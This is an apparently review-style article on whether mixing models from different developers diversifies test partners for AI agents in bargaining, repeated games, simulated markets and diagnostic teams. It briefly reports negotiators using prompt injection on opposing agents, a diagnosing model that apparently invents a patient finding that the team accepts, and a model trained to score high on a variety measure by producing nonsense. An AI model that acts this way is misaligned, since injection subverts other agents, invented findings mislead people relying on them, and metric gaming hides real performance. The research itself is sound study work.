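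Patience and developer seem to have mattered about equally in self-play. The buyer's average share rose from 40 percent in the patience setting that most favored the seller to 71 percent in the one that most favored the buyer. That 31-point difference is almost the same as the gap between OpenAI's models and Alibaba's. In a rough calculation from the published averages for all self-play deals, the developer accounts for about 13 percent of the total variation and patience for about 10 percent. Most of the rest is variation that neither explains, so a tester needs many negotiations with each partner to see either effect clearly.

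A tester can also vary a partner's strategy by changing its written instructions. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote prompts for agents that bargained with one another over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Liang and Xu count 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers in the competition. *Advancing AI Negotiations*, the 2025 paper, analyzes 180,098 of these negotiations and covers 278 participants.

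Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (such as showing empathy) and for dominance (such as pressing one's own interests). Agents with warm prompts reached more deals and earned more overall, but they earned fewer points per deal in the rental and job negotiations. Dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal but more often failed to reach one. A dominant partner therefore tests whether an agent can resist the partner's demands without losing the deal, and a warm partner tests whether it can benefit from the other side's eagerness to agree.

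These are correlations, because the participants chose how warm to make their prompts, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have written clearer ones. Some participants used prompt injection, which hides instructions in a message in the hope that the other model will obey them. Negotiating against models that do this can help testers find failures, but testers don't need another developer's model to set this up.

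In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra held the model fixed and varied the people instructing it. Participants wrote prompts for agents that would negotiate the sale of a used Toyota Camry. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so a deal gave them $4,000 to divide. Everyone wrote prompts for both roles and earned a bonus based on the agents' results, so all had the same goal.

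The instructions affected the results, which would otherwise have varied only because of the model's randomness. The participants' personal characteristics explained about 17 percent of the variation, even though the agents had no information about them. Embeddings of the prompts explained 63 percent, but this may overstate the prompts' effect, because an embedding contains many numbers and can match some variation by chance. Imas and colleagues report that using better models made little difference.

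These percentages aren't comparable with Liang and Xu's, because each depends on how much the researchers varied the prompts, models and payoffs. But they suggest that a tester could get considerable variety from one model by having many people write its prompts. The simplest way to compare this with using models from different developers would be to give the same prompts to several companies' models. If each model's results varied more across prompts than the models' averages differed from one another, new prompts would add more variety than new developers' models.

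### The language of negotiation

The language in which models bargain may also change their behavior, as it seemed to in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. Each game paired two different models from a set of four older ones: GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, and Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic.

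Language affected the ultimatum game most. Responders accepted 93 percent of the time in English, 87 percent in Punjabi and 84 percent in Gujarati. The 88 percent rate in Hindi was not significantly different from the rate in English. The average first offer was 43 out of 100 in English and 38 in Punjabi. In a game where a buyer and seller negotiated a price, Punjabi led to slightly longer negotiations, but no language significantly changed how the two sides divided the gains. When players exchanged resources, they traded about 16 percent more in the three Indian languages than in English, but what each side ended up with barely changed.

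The instructions may explain part of the contrast with English. In the Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati negotiations, the models were explicitly told to speak and bargain only in that language, but the English negotiations had no such instruction. The low Punjabi offers are stronger evidence that the language itself matters, because they were also significantly below the offers in Hindi and Gujarati, where the instruction was the same except for the language's name.

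Sinha and colleagues pooled the results from all pairs of models in their main comparisons, so those comparisons don't show whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models react to a change of language in the same way. A tester can check this by running each model against the same opponent in both languages and comparing how much its offers change.

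## Simulated markets and mixed-developer teams

In a negotiation, the tested agent usually faces one partner at a time, but in a market or a team it meets several at once, and their similarity directly affects the outcome. Traders who all sell together move the price, and reviewers who all miss the same flaw let it through. Experiments with such groups seem to give conflicting results on whether mixing developers helps. In the trading experiment by Ross and colleagues, sharing a developer made no measurable difference to how alike two models were. In a study of medical diagnosis, teams that combined three companies' models did better than teams built on one.

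### Capability and correlated trades

Ross and colleagues gave their seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per model and scenario. Then, for each of the 21 pairs of models, they calculated how closely the two models' departures from their own price-gap rules moved together.

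They then looked for what makes a pair alike, using a regression that included the pair's average capability and whether the two models shared a developer. They measured capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, and, separately, with MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test. On both measures, more capable pairs had more strongly correlated departures. The regression explained 47 percent of the variation between pairs with the Arena ratings and 58 percent with MMLU-Pro. Sharing a developer added little. If it had no effect, a difference at least as large as the observed one would still occur by chance 39 percent of the time with the Arena ratings and 28 percent with MMLU-Pro.

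The variance floor was about half of a single model's variance (0.010 against 0.021), so an unlimited panel would count as about two independent models. By the formula for the effective number of partners, the seven models in the experiment count as 1.8. Averaging five answers raises the correlation somewhat because it removes much of the randomness in individual trades.

The link with capability may come from weaker models' errors rather than from stronger models growing more alike. The models that Ross and colleagues list for these experiments range from Claude Sonnet 4.6 down to Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model that scores only 35 percent on MMLU-Pro. A model that often misreads a scenario will make departures that match no other model's, so pairs that include it will have low correlations. The capability measures also disagree about OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, which ranks third of the eight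 listed models on Arena ratings but seventh on MMLU-Pro.

### Would more developers help?

Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated failures, but their panel is too small to support this. Its seven models come from a list of eight, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so only three of its 21 pairs share a developer. By a rough calculation, those three pairs would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations more alike than the rest for the difference to be statistically significant, so a moderate developer effect would probably go undetected.

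The 21 pairs also overlap. Each model belongs to six of them, so one unusual model shifts six data points at once. An ordinary regression treats the pairs as independent, which makes its results look more certain than they are. This weakens the finding about capability as well as the one about developers.

Ross and colleagues support their conclusion by noting that two highly capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weak models from the same company. These pairs differ both in capability and in whether the models share a developer, so the comparison doesn't show whether a tester adding another strong partner would get more variety from a strong model by a company already in the pool or an equally strong one from elsewhere.

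Each model's rule used only the price gap, so some of the shared departures may also be sensible reactions to trends, volatility and analysts' views. Adding these three features to each rule would show how much correlation remains. If most of it disappeared, the models would be responding to the same information in the same way, and a competent model from an eighth company would probably do so too. A tester would then get more variety by giving partners different information than by adding developers. Any remaining correlation would be better evidence of habits that the information doesn't explain, which another developer's model might or might not share.

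The experiment provides reasonable evidence of a large shared component in these trading decisions, at least among the stronger models, but it barely constrains the size of the developer component.

### What false commentary did to a market

Ross and colleagues also ran simulated markets, in which similar behavior was at first an advantage. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Traders running on a language model shared the market with traders who bought and sold at random. As models replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. When models made up the whole market, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The more aggressively a model traded on a given price gap, the closer it kept the price to the true value.

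The researchers then gave every trader eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high. If the price is 100 and the displayed value of 120 is correct, a trader who believes the comments lowers its estimate to about 90 and sells when it should buy. In markets made up entirely of models, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. The share of the models' orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100 percent with neutral comments to 68 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the false ones.

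Each of these markets used only one model, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture would have resisted the false comments better. There is some reason to doubt that it would, since models from both companies went wrong in the same way. But the comments also told traders to use the lower estimate, so the traders may have failed partly because they were following an instruction. Their errors were correlated because of what they read, and even models with very different dispositions could act alike if they all trusted the same false source.

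### Teams that converged despite mixing

The market runs do not show what happens when models from several developers work together. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with teams that wrote code, screened résumés and reviewed scientific papers. Most of their teams ran on a single model, with a different role for each agent. For example, one reviewer might focus on a program's security and another on its readability. The agents scored the work, received feedback from the rest of the team and scored it again, for five rounds.

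The agents' scores converged, with their variance falling to about half of its initial level or less in most settings. The team's average also settled, changing less than about a fifth as much in the final round as in the first. In the hiring task, the researchers gave one evaluator biased instructions for two rounds. The bias spread to the other evaluators and persisted after the researchers removed the instructions.

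Ganesh and colleagues then tried 16 mixed arrangements of models from developers such as Alibaba, Moonshot and Nvidia, and found the same trends and harms. They conclude that mixing models does not reduce the risks, but the design of the mixed teams limits how far this conclusion generalizes.

| Task | Mixed arrangements | How the models were divided |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 6 | One model writes the code, another supplies all four reviewers |
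| Hiring | 4 | Each of the four evaluators runs on a different model |
| Paper review | 6 | Three models take the roles of author, meta-reviewer and reviewer |

In the code teams, the four reviewers whose scores the researchers tracked all ran on the same model. The same seems true of the three paper reviewers, because their six arrangements are the six ways to assign three models to three roles. Only the four hiring arrangements mixed developers within the scoring panel. The other 12 show that a reviewer panel built on one model still converges when it judges another model's work, which is much less surprising.

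Convergence over five rounds also doesn't measure how varied a team was at the start. Suppose the variance among a single-model team's scores falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and a mixed team's falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Both variances halve, but the mixed team ends with more variety than the single-model team had at the start. Ganesh and colleagues show that mixed teams follow the same trend as single-model teams, but they don't estimate how much mixing changed the level of variety.

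Their results on individual tasks show more about what different developers' models have in common. In the code task, working in a team reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But some flaws became more common over the rounds in code that the reviewers considered ready to use, and several of these, including unsafe redirection to other web addresses, were the same for different companies' models. In paper review, the gap between the average scores of different research fields widened over the rounds, and models from different companies favored the same fields.

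Both patterns suggest a shared component, but the 280 programming prompts came from a collection designed to elicit insecure code, so the common flaws partly reflect the choice of prompts. Some fields may also have had better papers among the 1,950 submissions. Neither factor explains why the patterns grew as the agents talked.

### Long conversations without a topic

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three agents talk for 200 to 1,000 rounds with no topic, role or goal. They turned each stretch of ten rounds into an embedding. They measured variety within a conversation as each stretch's distance from the opening stretch, and variety between conversations as the distance between corresponding stretches of separate runs.

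The agents kept using new words, but what they said soon stopped moving further in meaning from the opening. When people on Reddit and teams of models discussed the same six questions at the same length, the people moved further from the opening, with an average distance of 0.51 compared with 0.37 for the models. Many more people than models took part in each discussion, but adjusting for the number of contributors reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.13.

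In one of 13 attempts to prevent this narrowing, Kong and colleagues replaced three copies of one model with a team of GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Variety within a conversation fell by 0.011, indistinguishable from no change. Variety between conversations fell by 0.086, a statistically significant drop. Mixing therefore didn't help and may have made separate conversations more alike. However, the comparison included only three mixed conversations, and the researchers describe it as exploratory.

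Neither measure compares the three agents with one another. If GPT-4-mini always talked about rivers, DeepSeek-V3 about machines and Phi-4 about music, every stretch of conversation would have nearly the same average meaning, and the team would score close to zero for variety even though its members never discussed the same subject. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about whether different developers' models behave alike, though it is good evidence that adding developers doesn't keep a conversation moving to new subjects.

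Other results in the same study suggest that long conversations don't erase the differences between models. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier on short conversations to recognize which of five models had written a text. On 1,000-round conversations between copies of each model, it was right 97 percent of the time, and its accuracy rose from 93 percent in the first 200 rounds to 99 percent in the last 200. The models also drifted in different directions on some themes. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna moved toward collectivism, while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 moved toward individualism. Each model's conversations narrowed, but toward partly different endpoints. A classifier can succeed on style alone, so its accuracy doesn't establish that the models have different dispositions.

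The narrowing may not require interaction between agents. A single model continuing its own text showed the same early movement followed by a slowdown. Kong and colleagues suggest that a model's earlier output shapes what it writes next, so phrases that were common at the start become more and more likely. In a team, every agent reads the same growing history, which would pull models from different companies toward the same material.

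One of their other attempts shows why a tester shouldn't pursue measured variety for its own sake. The researchers trained a small Qwen model with rewards for moving away from what it had already written. Variety between conversations rose by 0.259, the only statistically significant increase on that measure in the 13 attempts, because the model repeated nonsense that differed from run to run.

### Teams that gained accuracy from mixing

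Evidence for mixing models from different developers comes mainly from tasks with a correct answer. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave patients' symptoms to teams of three language models acting as doctors. The symptoms came from about 500 cases of rare disease and 165 complex cases from medical journals. Each doctor read the discussion so far and submitted a ranked list of diagnoses. A supervisor, normally OpenAI's o4-mini, challenged their suggestions and wrote the final list. All the doctors had the same instructions, so the teams differed only in their models.

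| Doctors | Rare diseases: correct diagnosis ranked first | Rare diseases: correct diagnosis in top ten | Complex cases: correct diagnosis ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, working alone | 37.6% | 56.4% | 32.1% |
| Three copies of o4-mini | 32.7% | 52.3% | 35.8% |
| Three copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6% | 51.9% | 33.9% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.3% | 57.1% | 32.7% |
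| One of each | 39.3% | 61.4% | 36.4% |

The mixed team came first in every column, but some of its leads are tiny. On the complex cases, it beat three copies of o4-mini by a single patient. It ranked the correct rare disease first 2.7 percentage points more often than the best single-company team, a difference of about 13 patients, and the published figures have no margins of error. Its 4.3-point lead in placing the correct disease in the top ten is more convincing. The mixed team also ranked the correct rare disease first most often when a program that matched diagnoses to standard disease names replaced the language-model judge. On the hardest set, which had 40 patients, it led under each of three supervisors.

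The teams of Gemini and Claude doctors described as single-company included models from two developers, because o4-mini supervised them. Gemini alone ranked the right diagnosis first in 20 percent of the complex cases, while three Gemini doctors with an o4-mini supervisor did so in 34 percent. On its own, o4-mini got 32 percent, so much of that improvement may have come from the supervisor. In several rows, the experiment therefore compares teams from two companies with teams from three, which could hide part of the benefit of adding a second developer.

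The overlap between companies also varied from pair to pair. On the 40 hardest cases, Yuan and colleagues divided the number of cases that two single-company teams both solved by the number that at least one solved. This ratio was 0.75 for the Gemini and Claude teams, 0.27 for the o4-mini and Gemini teams, and 0.23 for the o4-mini and Claude teams. A team that already had a Gemini doctor would have gained more new knowledge from o4-mini than from Claude, although either would have added one developer.

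Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, make a broader claim: two diverse agents can match or outperform 16 similar ones. By diversity they mean differences in models, instructions or tools. Their explanation uses the idea of an effective channel, which is a line of reasoning that isn't redundant with the others. If each channel uncovers a fraction α of the evidence still missing, then K channels recover at least this share of what there is to know about the answer:

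1 − (1 − α)^K

With α at 0.3, one channel recovers 30 percent of the evidence, two recover 51 percent and five recover 83 percent. Sixteen agents that all reason the same way count as one channel, so together they still recover only 30 percent. Even when every agent reasons differently, each additional agent adds less because there is less evidence left to find.

The experiments support the general idea better than the claim about two agents and 16. One comparison set a mixture of small Qwen, Llama and Mistral models against the average of the three models working separately. A mixture can beat that average just by including the strongest of the three, so the best single model would be a harder and fairer standard. Another comparison used the same pool of three models and changed only the agents' personas. On grade-school math problems, two agents with different personas voted for the right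 answer 87.3 percent of the time, while 16 with the same persona did so 89.7 percent of the time. At equal team size, different personas did improve results in most comparisons, by as much as 10 points when eight agents debated math problems. Both sides already mixed developers, so this gain was in addition to any effect of mixing models.

### How discussion uses up variety

Separating a team's initial variety from its final variety makes the findings for and against mixing easier to reconcile. A team can benefit from different opening suggestions and still end in complete agreement. In one case that Yuan and colleagues describe, a patient had a small jaw, a high palate and an abnormal chest. Three copies of o4-mini never suggested the right diagnosis, a rare syndrome that affects the jaw and ribs. In the mixed team, o4-mini also missed it at first, but the Gemini doctor put it third on its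 list. By the next round, o4-mini had ranked it first, and the others followed.

Later in the transcript, after o4-mini had ranked the syndrome first, the Gemini doctor said the patient had gaps in the back of the ribs, a telltale sign of that syndrome. Nobody in the printed discussion had reported this finding. The Claude doctor called it a game-changer, and the supervisor cited it as the basis for the team's unanimous decision. The decision was right, but three developers' models and a supervisor had all accepted a detail that one of them apparently made up, so their final agreement was hardly four independent opinions.

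Discussion can also lead a team to drop a correct answer. In another case, o4-mini correctly identified a kidney disease on its own. In the mixed team, it ranked the disease first, but Gemini ranked it sixth and Claude left it out. On its next turn, o4-mini dropped the disease too. A team of three o4-mini copies kept the disease first throughout, so in this case adding models from other developers made the team worse.

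A rough calculation shows how far a mixed team can fall short of its members' combined knowledge. On the rare diseases, o4-mini, Gemini and Claude working alone had the right diagnosis in their top ten in 53, 56 and 55 percent of cases. If their misses had been independent, at least one of the three would have listed it in 91 percent of cases. The mixed team listed it in 61 percent. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because some patients are hard for every model and the team could keep only ten of up to 30 suggestions. The rest comes from overlap in what the three models know and from correct suggestions that the team discarded during discussion.

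The way a discussion is organized can greatly affect the variety of ideas it produces, even when the model stays the same. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents write research proposals on 20 topics, with 50 separate discussions per topic. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct ideas in a set. All the teams in the main experiment ran on DeepSeek-V3. Groups of agents playing junior researchers scored 8.1, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.7. Differences in the agents' descriptions and working arrangements thus made the junior groups' score more than 70 percent higher, with no change of developer. Judged quality differed much less and favored the expert groups, which scored 8.5 out of 10 against 7.9 for the junior groups.

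Chen and colleagues attribute much of the loss to agents' tendency to defer to a senior colleague, but their scores don't fully fit this explanation. Groups with a designated leader scored 6.9, the second-highest result and well above the 5.6 of groups with no roles. The evidence for deference within a discussion is clearer. Messages from the leader's collaborators had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening message, while later messages in the junior groups had an average similarity of 0.44 to the first speaker's. Some of that difference comes from collaborators following instructions, because the leader had assigned each of them a subject.

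Increasing the team from three agents to seven raised the average Vendi score within a topic by only 7 percent, from 3.1 to 3.3. Discussions started with more varied ideas when agents wrote theirs down before seeing anyone else's. Chen and colleagues also report that their findings about team structure held for teams combining DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the structure of a discussion evidently still matters when a team mixes models from different developers.

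Whether models from different developers can help one another also depends on the task. They can when they have different knowledge, as they seem to with rare diseases, but discussion doesn't help when they all miss the same security flaw, because none of them suggests the right answer. Neither result shows how much the same models would differ from one another on another task.

### Accuracy and strategic variety

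Combining models can improve accuracy without adding strategic variety, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose one model knows a great deal about kidney disease and another about bone disorders, so together they diagnose more patients than either does alone. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two models might both open with cooperation, forgive one defection and retaliate after two, so pairing them would add no variety in strategy.

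Suppose two models have the same medical knowledge, but one forgives a betrayal and the other never does. Pairing them would not improve any diagnosis, but an agent tested against both would face two quite different response profiles. The effective channels of Yang and colleagues would not capture this difference, because they count only information about a correct answer, and most choices in bargaining and repeated games have no correct answer.

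Of the market and team experiments, Ross and colleagues' trading panel comes closest to measuring strategic behavior, since it records each model's actions and how they depart from its usual pattern. But each model responded to a fixed scenario, and no opponent reacted to its trades. None of the team studies measured how readily the members cooperate, forgive or exploit.

Convergence through discussion is also a smaller problem for many partner pools than for teams. If a tester runs six separate matches, the six partners never read each other's messages, so discussion can't reduce whatever variety they start with. The problem returns when several partners share a conversation, for example to discuss how much each will pay into a common fund. Six models from six companies might propose different contributions at first, then all settle on the first speaker's figure. The tested agent would then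 face a single group opinion, which could depend more on the order in which the partners spoke than on who built them.

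## Testing whether a given pool is diverse

How much variety another developer adds depends on the models and the task, so a tester has to measure it for the pool at hand. One way to do this has six steps:

1. Put every candidate partner through the same situations, against the same opponents.
2. Record each partner's response profile.
3. Remove the behavior that any competent player would show.
4. Correlate what remains.
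5. Group the partners that respond alike.
6. Drop each developer in turn and see whether the tested agent's score, ranking or worst result changes.

Published work supports most of the individual steps. Game studies already use scripted opponents and response profiles, and Ross and colleagues removed a fitted rule from each model's trades before correlating the rest. Research on game-playing agents groups partners by the replies they call for. The last step builds on a known flaw in rating systems: duplicate opponents distort scores. The combination of steps, the adaptations to repeated games, and the calculations in the example below are new. Nobody has validated the whole procedure on a pool of language models.

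### What company names leave out

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that two models coming from different companies is weak evidence that they are independent, because they can still share training text, a base model or evaluations. The article is about software security, where AI models increasingly write, defend and attack code. Ghanem therefore proposes measuring each pair. When one model writes code and another checks it, the measure is the fraction of the writer's flaws that the checker misses, divided by the fraction it misses of flaws from other sources. If the checker misses 30 percent of the writer's flaws but only 10 percent of the others, the ratio is 3. Independent models would have a ratio of 1.

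The article reports no new experiment and does not test its hypothesis that measured overlap in data, ancestry and training predicts this ratio better than company names do. Its advice to measure each pair, and to measure again after every model update, applies equally well to games.

Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, used three sets of hard science questions to test eight ways of choosing a pool from 23 models, including by size, accuracy, model family and variety of errors. The models' errors didn't group by developer. DeepSeek-V4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 made very similar errors, which differed from those of Alibaba's Qwen3. Advertised specialties were no more useful for choosing models, since versions of Llama 3.1 8B tuned for physics and chemistry did worse than the general version even in those fields.

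Larger pools usually did worse than their best member, and pools of models from one family came closest to matching or beating their best member. This probably doesn't apply to pools of partners used to test an agent. Each pool in the experiment had to produce one answer, by sending the question to one model, taking a vote or asking a judge, so a weak model could displace a correct answer. Partners play separate matches, so their moves aren't combined, and a partner that plays badly may still expose a weakness in the tested agent.

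*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) found a clearer benefit from mixing companies. On true-or-false medical questions, error correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. On general-knowledge questions the gap was smaller, at about 0.8 within families and 0.6 to 0.7 between them. These are correlations between hidden scores that the researchers assume lie behind each answer, so they are higher than correlations between the errors themselves.

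When models for the medical questions were chosen by accuracy alone, the first four were all from OpenAI. At each step, Turkmen and colleagues instead added the model that contributed the most new information about the right answer. Their method chose two OpenAI models, then Qwen, Kimi and Gemini, and lowered the error rate of a five-model group from 17.0 to 16.3 percent. A third rule, which put more weight on avoiding redundancy, picked weak models and did worse than both.

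A tester could build a partner pool in the same stepwise way. However, a game with no right answer has no direct equivalent of "new information about the right answer", so the tester has to look for new behavior instead.

### Recording how each partner responds

Scripted opponents make the comparison fair, because they follow the same rules whichever partner they face. Affonso implemented 13 of them for the cooperation games. Besides tit-for-tat and the constant strategies, they include a generous tit-for-tat that forgives a tenth of defections, a suspicious one that opens with a defection, and an opponent that punishes with increasingly long runs of defection. The list has near-duplicates. For example, "mirror" copies the other player's last move, like tit-for-tat, so using all 13 gives extra weight to that kind of play.

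It would also help to add an opponent that defects once in the middle of the game and cooperates in every other round. This would show whether a partner retaliates and how long it takes to cooperate again, if it ever does.

The response profile should then include the opening move, the cooperation rate after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, how long the partner takes to forgive, and its behavior in the last round. For bargaining, the profile should include the opening demand, the concessions a partner makes when the other side gives way or holds firm, and the worst offer it accepts. Each partner should play both buyer and seller.

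### Removing competent play

Ross and colleagues fitted each model's rule on one set of scenarios and measured departures from it on another, so that the rule couldn't be fitted to noise in the scenarios used for the comparison. Their rule has a clear meaning in trading, where a competent trader buys when the price is below the true value. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, the fitted rule may itself be the disposition the tester wants to compare.

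If the rule predicts a partner's move from the opponent's previous one, subtracting its predictions would also remove the difference between a partner that reciprocates, such as Claude Opus 4.6, and one that nearly always defects, such as GPT-5 Nano. The tester should therefore compare the fitted rules as well as the departures from them.

Subtracting the pool's average behavior doesn't work either. The partners' departures from that average would add up to zero in each situation, and if all n partners' departures were equally variable, their average correlation would be −1/(n − 1). For six partners that is −0.2, no matter how alike the partners are.

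The standard for competent play should come from outside the pool. Because the opponents follow scripts, the tester can calculate the best reply to each one and exclude situations where that reply is obvious, such as the tenth round against a constant defector. The round after an unfamiliar opponent's first defection is more informative, since forgiving and retaliating are both defensible. The correlations are worth reporting both with and without the excluded situations, because a tester with a flexible enough standard can dismiss any agreement as competent play.

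### Grouping six models

Affonso's published figures for six models show how grouping works. The table gives the percentage of the time each model cooperated.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | Sharp drop (no figure) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
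| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The first two figures can serve as coordinates, so that the straight-line distance between two models measures how different they are. Among the first five models, the largest distance is 21 points, between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1. GPT-5 Nano is at least 70 points from each of the five. Any reasonable cutoff therefore puts those five models, which come from three developers, in one group and GPT-5 Nano alone in another.

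Correlation would be misleading here. With two figures per model, the correlation between any two models can only be 1 or −1, and it is 1 for every pair because all six models cooperate more after cooperation. By that measure, GPT-5 Nano would look the same as Claude Opus 4.6. Correlations become useful only when each profile covers many situations.

Adding the last round splits the large group. The two Claude models still cooperated more than half the time in that round, while Gemini 3 Pro never did and GPT-4.1 did so once in 68 games. Gemini 3 Flash probably belongs with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1, since Affonso describes a sharp drop in its cooperation at the end. The three measures together give three groups: the Claude models, the Gemini models with GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 Nano. The last round alone would again give two groups, but with GPT-5 Nano alongside Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1.

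The split is unlikely to be noise. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in none of 61 last rounds, so its true cooperation rate is probably below about 5 percent. However, the six models didn't all face the same opponents, so these data don't fully meet the procedure's first requirement.

### Do the groups call for different replies?

Partners can behave differently without testing different skills. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) warns that some measures of behavioral variety produce "superficially different teammates". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, addressed this problem by choosing test partners based on the best response to each one.

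In one study, researchers trained candidate partners with rewards for particular behaviors, then trained a best reply to each candidate, meaning an agent that plays as well as possible with that partner. They described each reply by how often certain events occurred during play. To measure how varied a set of replies was, they calculated the determinant of the matrix of similarities between them. For two replies with similarity s, where identical replies have s = 1, the determinant is 1 − s², so it is 0 for identical replies and 1 for unrelated ones. In the cooking game Overcooked, choosing partners by this measure produced more varied replies than choosing them by their own behavior.

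We can do this calculation roughly for the six models if we assume that each partner reacts only to the agent's previous move, at the rates in the table, and that the payoffs are those of Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma. In the middle of a game against Claude Opus 4.6, the agent earns about 2.8 points per round by cooperating steadily, 2.4 by alternating, and 1.2 by defecting steadily. Against GPT-4.1, the same strategies earn about 2.2, 2.0, and 1.1. Steady cooperation also earns the most against the other three members of the large group. Against GPT-5 Nano, it earns almost nothing, while steady defection earns about 1.

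The last round changes the best reply only slightly. Gemini 3 Pro defects in round ten whatever the agent does, so the agent can also defect in round nine and gain about 1.8 points. If Claude Opus 4.6 reacts in round ten as it does on average, the same defection would gain the agent about 1.9 points and then lose it 3.5. The best replies are therefore nine rounds of cooperation and one defection against the Claude models, eight and two against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1, and ten defections against GPT-5 Nano. The models still fall into three groups, but an agent that treated the first two as one would lose less than 2 points in a match worth more than 20.

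Training a best reply to each commercial model would be expensive. A tester could instead run a fixed set of simple agents against every partner and record which agent does best with each. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for testing teamwork, does a similar check by pairing each partner's best reply with all the other partners. If a reply scores well with several partners, those partners overlap. Most of the library's test partners needed different replies, but some overlapped, especially those of the same type.

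### Dropping one developer at a time

Redundant partners can distort a test's results. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) showed that an agent's Elo rating, a measure of skill used in chess, rises when the pool includes many copies of an opponent it beats. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) added eight clones to a set of eight agents and found that errors in ranking the original eight generally increased.

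Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which weights opponents by their role in an equilibrium of the full results table, so adding a copy of an opponent does not change the ratings. It applies only to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, which excludes the prisoner's dilemma. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) extends this protection against copies to more general games.

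Dropping one developer at a time is a simpler check. The next table shows the results for two imaginary agents, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The scores are in points per round, use the same assumptions as before, and leave out the first and last rounds.

| Pool | Cooperator's average | Defector's average | Cooperator's worst | Defector's worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six models | 2.10 | 1.09 | 0.06 | 1.01 |
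| Without Anthropic | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.06 | 1.01 |
| Without Google | 1.94 | 1.11 | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| Without OpenAI | 2.59 | 1.12 | 2.33 | 1.01 |
| Without GPT-5 Nano only | 2.51 | 1.11 | 2.17 | 1.01 |

The cooperator has the higher average in every pool. By worst result, the defector ranks higher in the full pool, but the cooperator ranks higher once OpenAI's two models are removed. Removing GPT-5 Nano alone has the same effect, and GPT-4.1 contributes nothing to it. Of the 15 ways to remove two of the six models, only the five that include GPT-5 Nano change the ranking by worst result. The drop-one-developer test needs this comparison with other removals of the same size, because otherwise the effect of one unusual model can be mistaken for an effect of its developer.

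A change in the average is harder to interpret. Removing Anthropic lowers the cooperator's average by 0.33 points, although three similar partners remain, because GPT-5 Nano now makes up a quarter of the pool instead of a sixth. With the large group and GPT-5 Nano weighted equally, the average falls only from 1.28 to 1.20, so most of the original drop comes from the change in the pool's proportions. A developer that looks redundant for one agent may also matter for another.

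### Where the test can mislead

Too few matches make a pool look more diverse than it is. Random variation lowers the measured correlation between two partners to the true correlation times the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same partner. If two partners have a true correlation of 0.8 and each profile has a reliability of 0.5, the measured correlation will be about 0.4. Ten such partners would appear to have an effective number of 2.2 instead of 1.2. A tester can detect the problem by splitting each partner's matches in half and checking how well the two resulting profiles agree.

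*Business Arena* (2026) ran each model ten times in a simulated marketplace and found that differences between runs of the same model accounted for 35 percent of the variation in final wealth. The average of five runs had a reliability of 0.89 and the average of ten had 0.94, which implies about 0.63 for a single run. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) argues that about five runs help considerably in question answering, but that strategic play needs more because each move depends on the opponent's.

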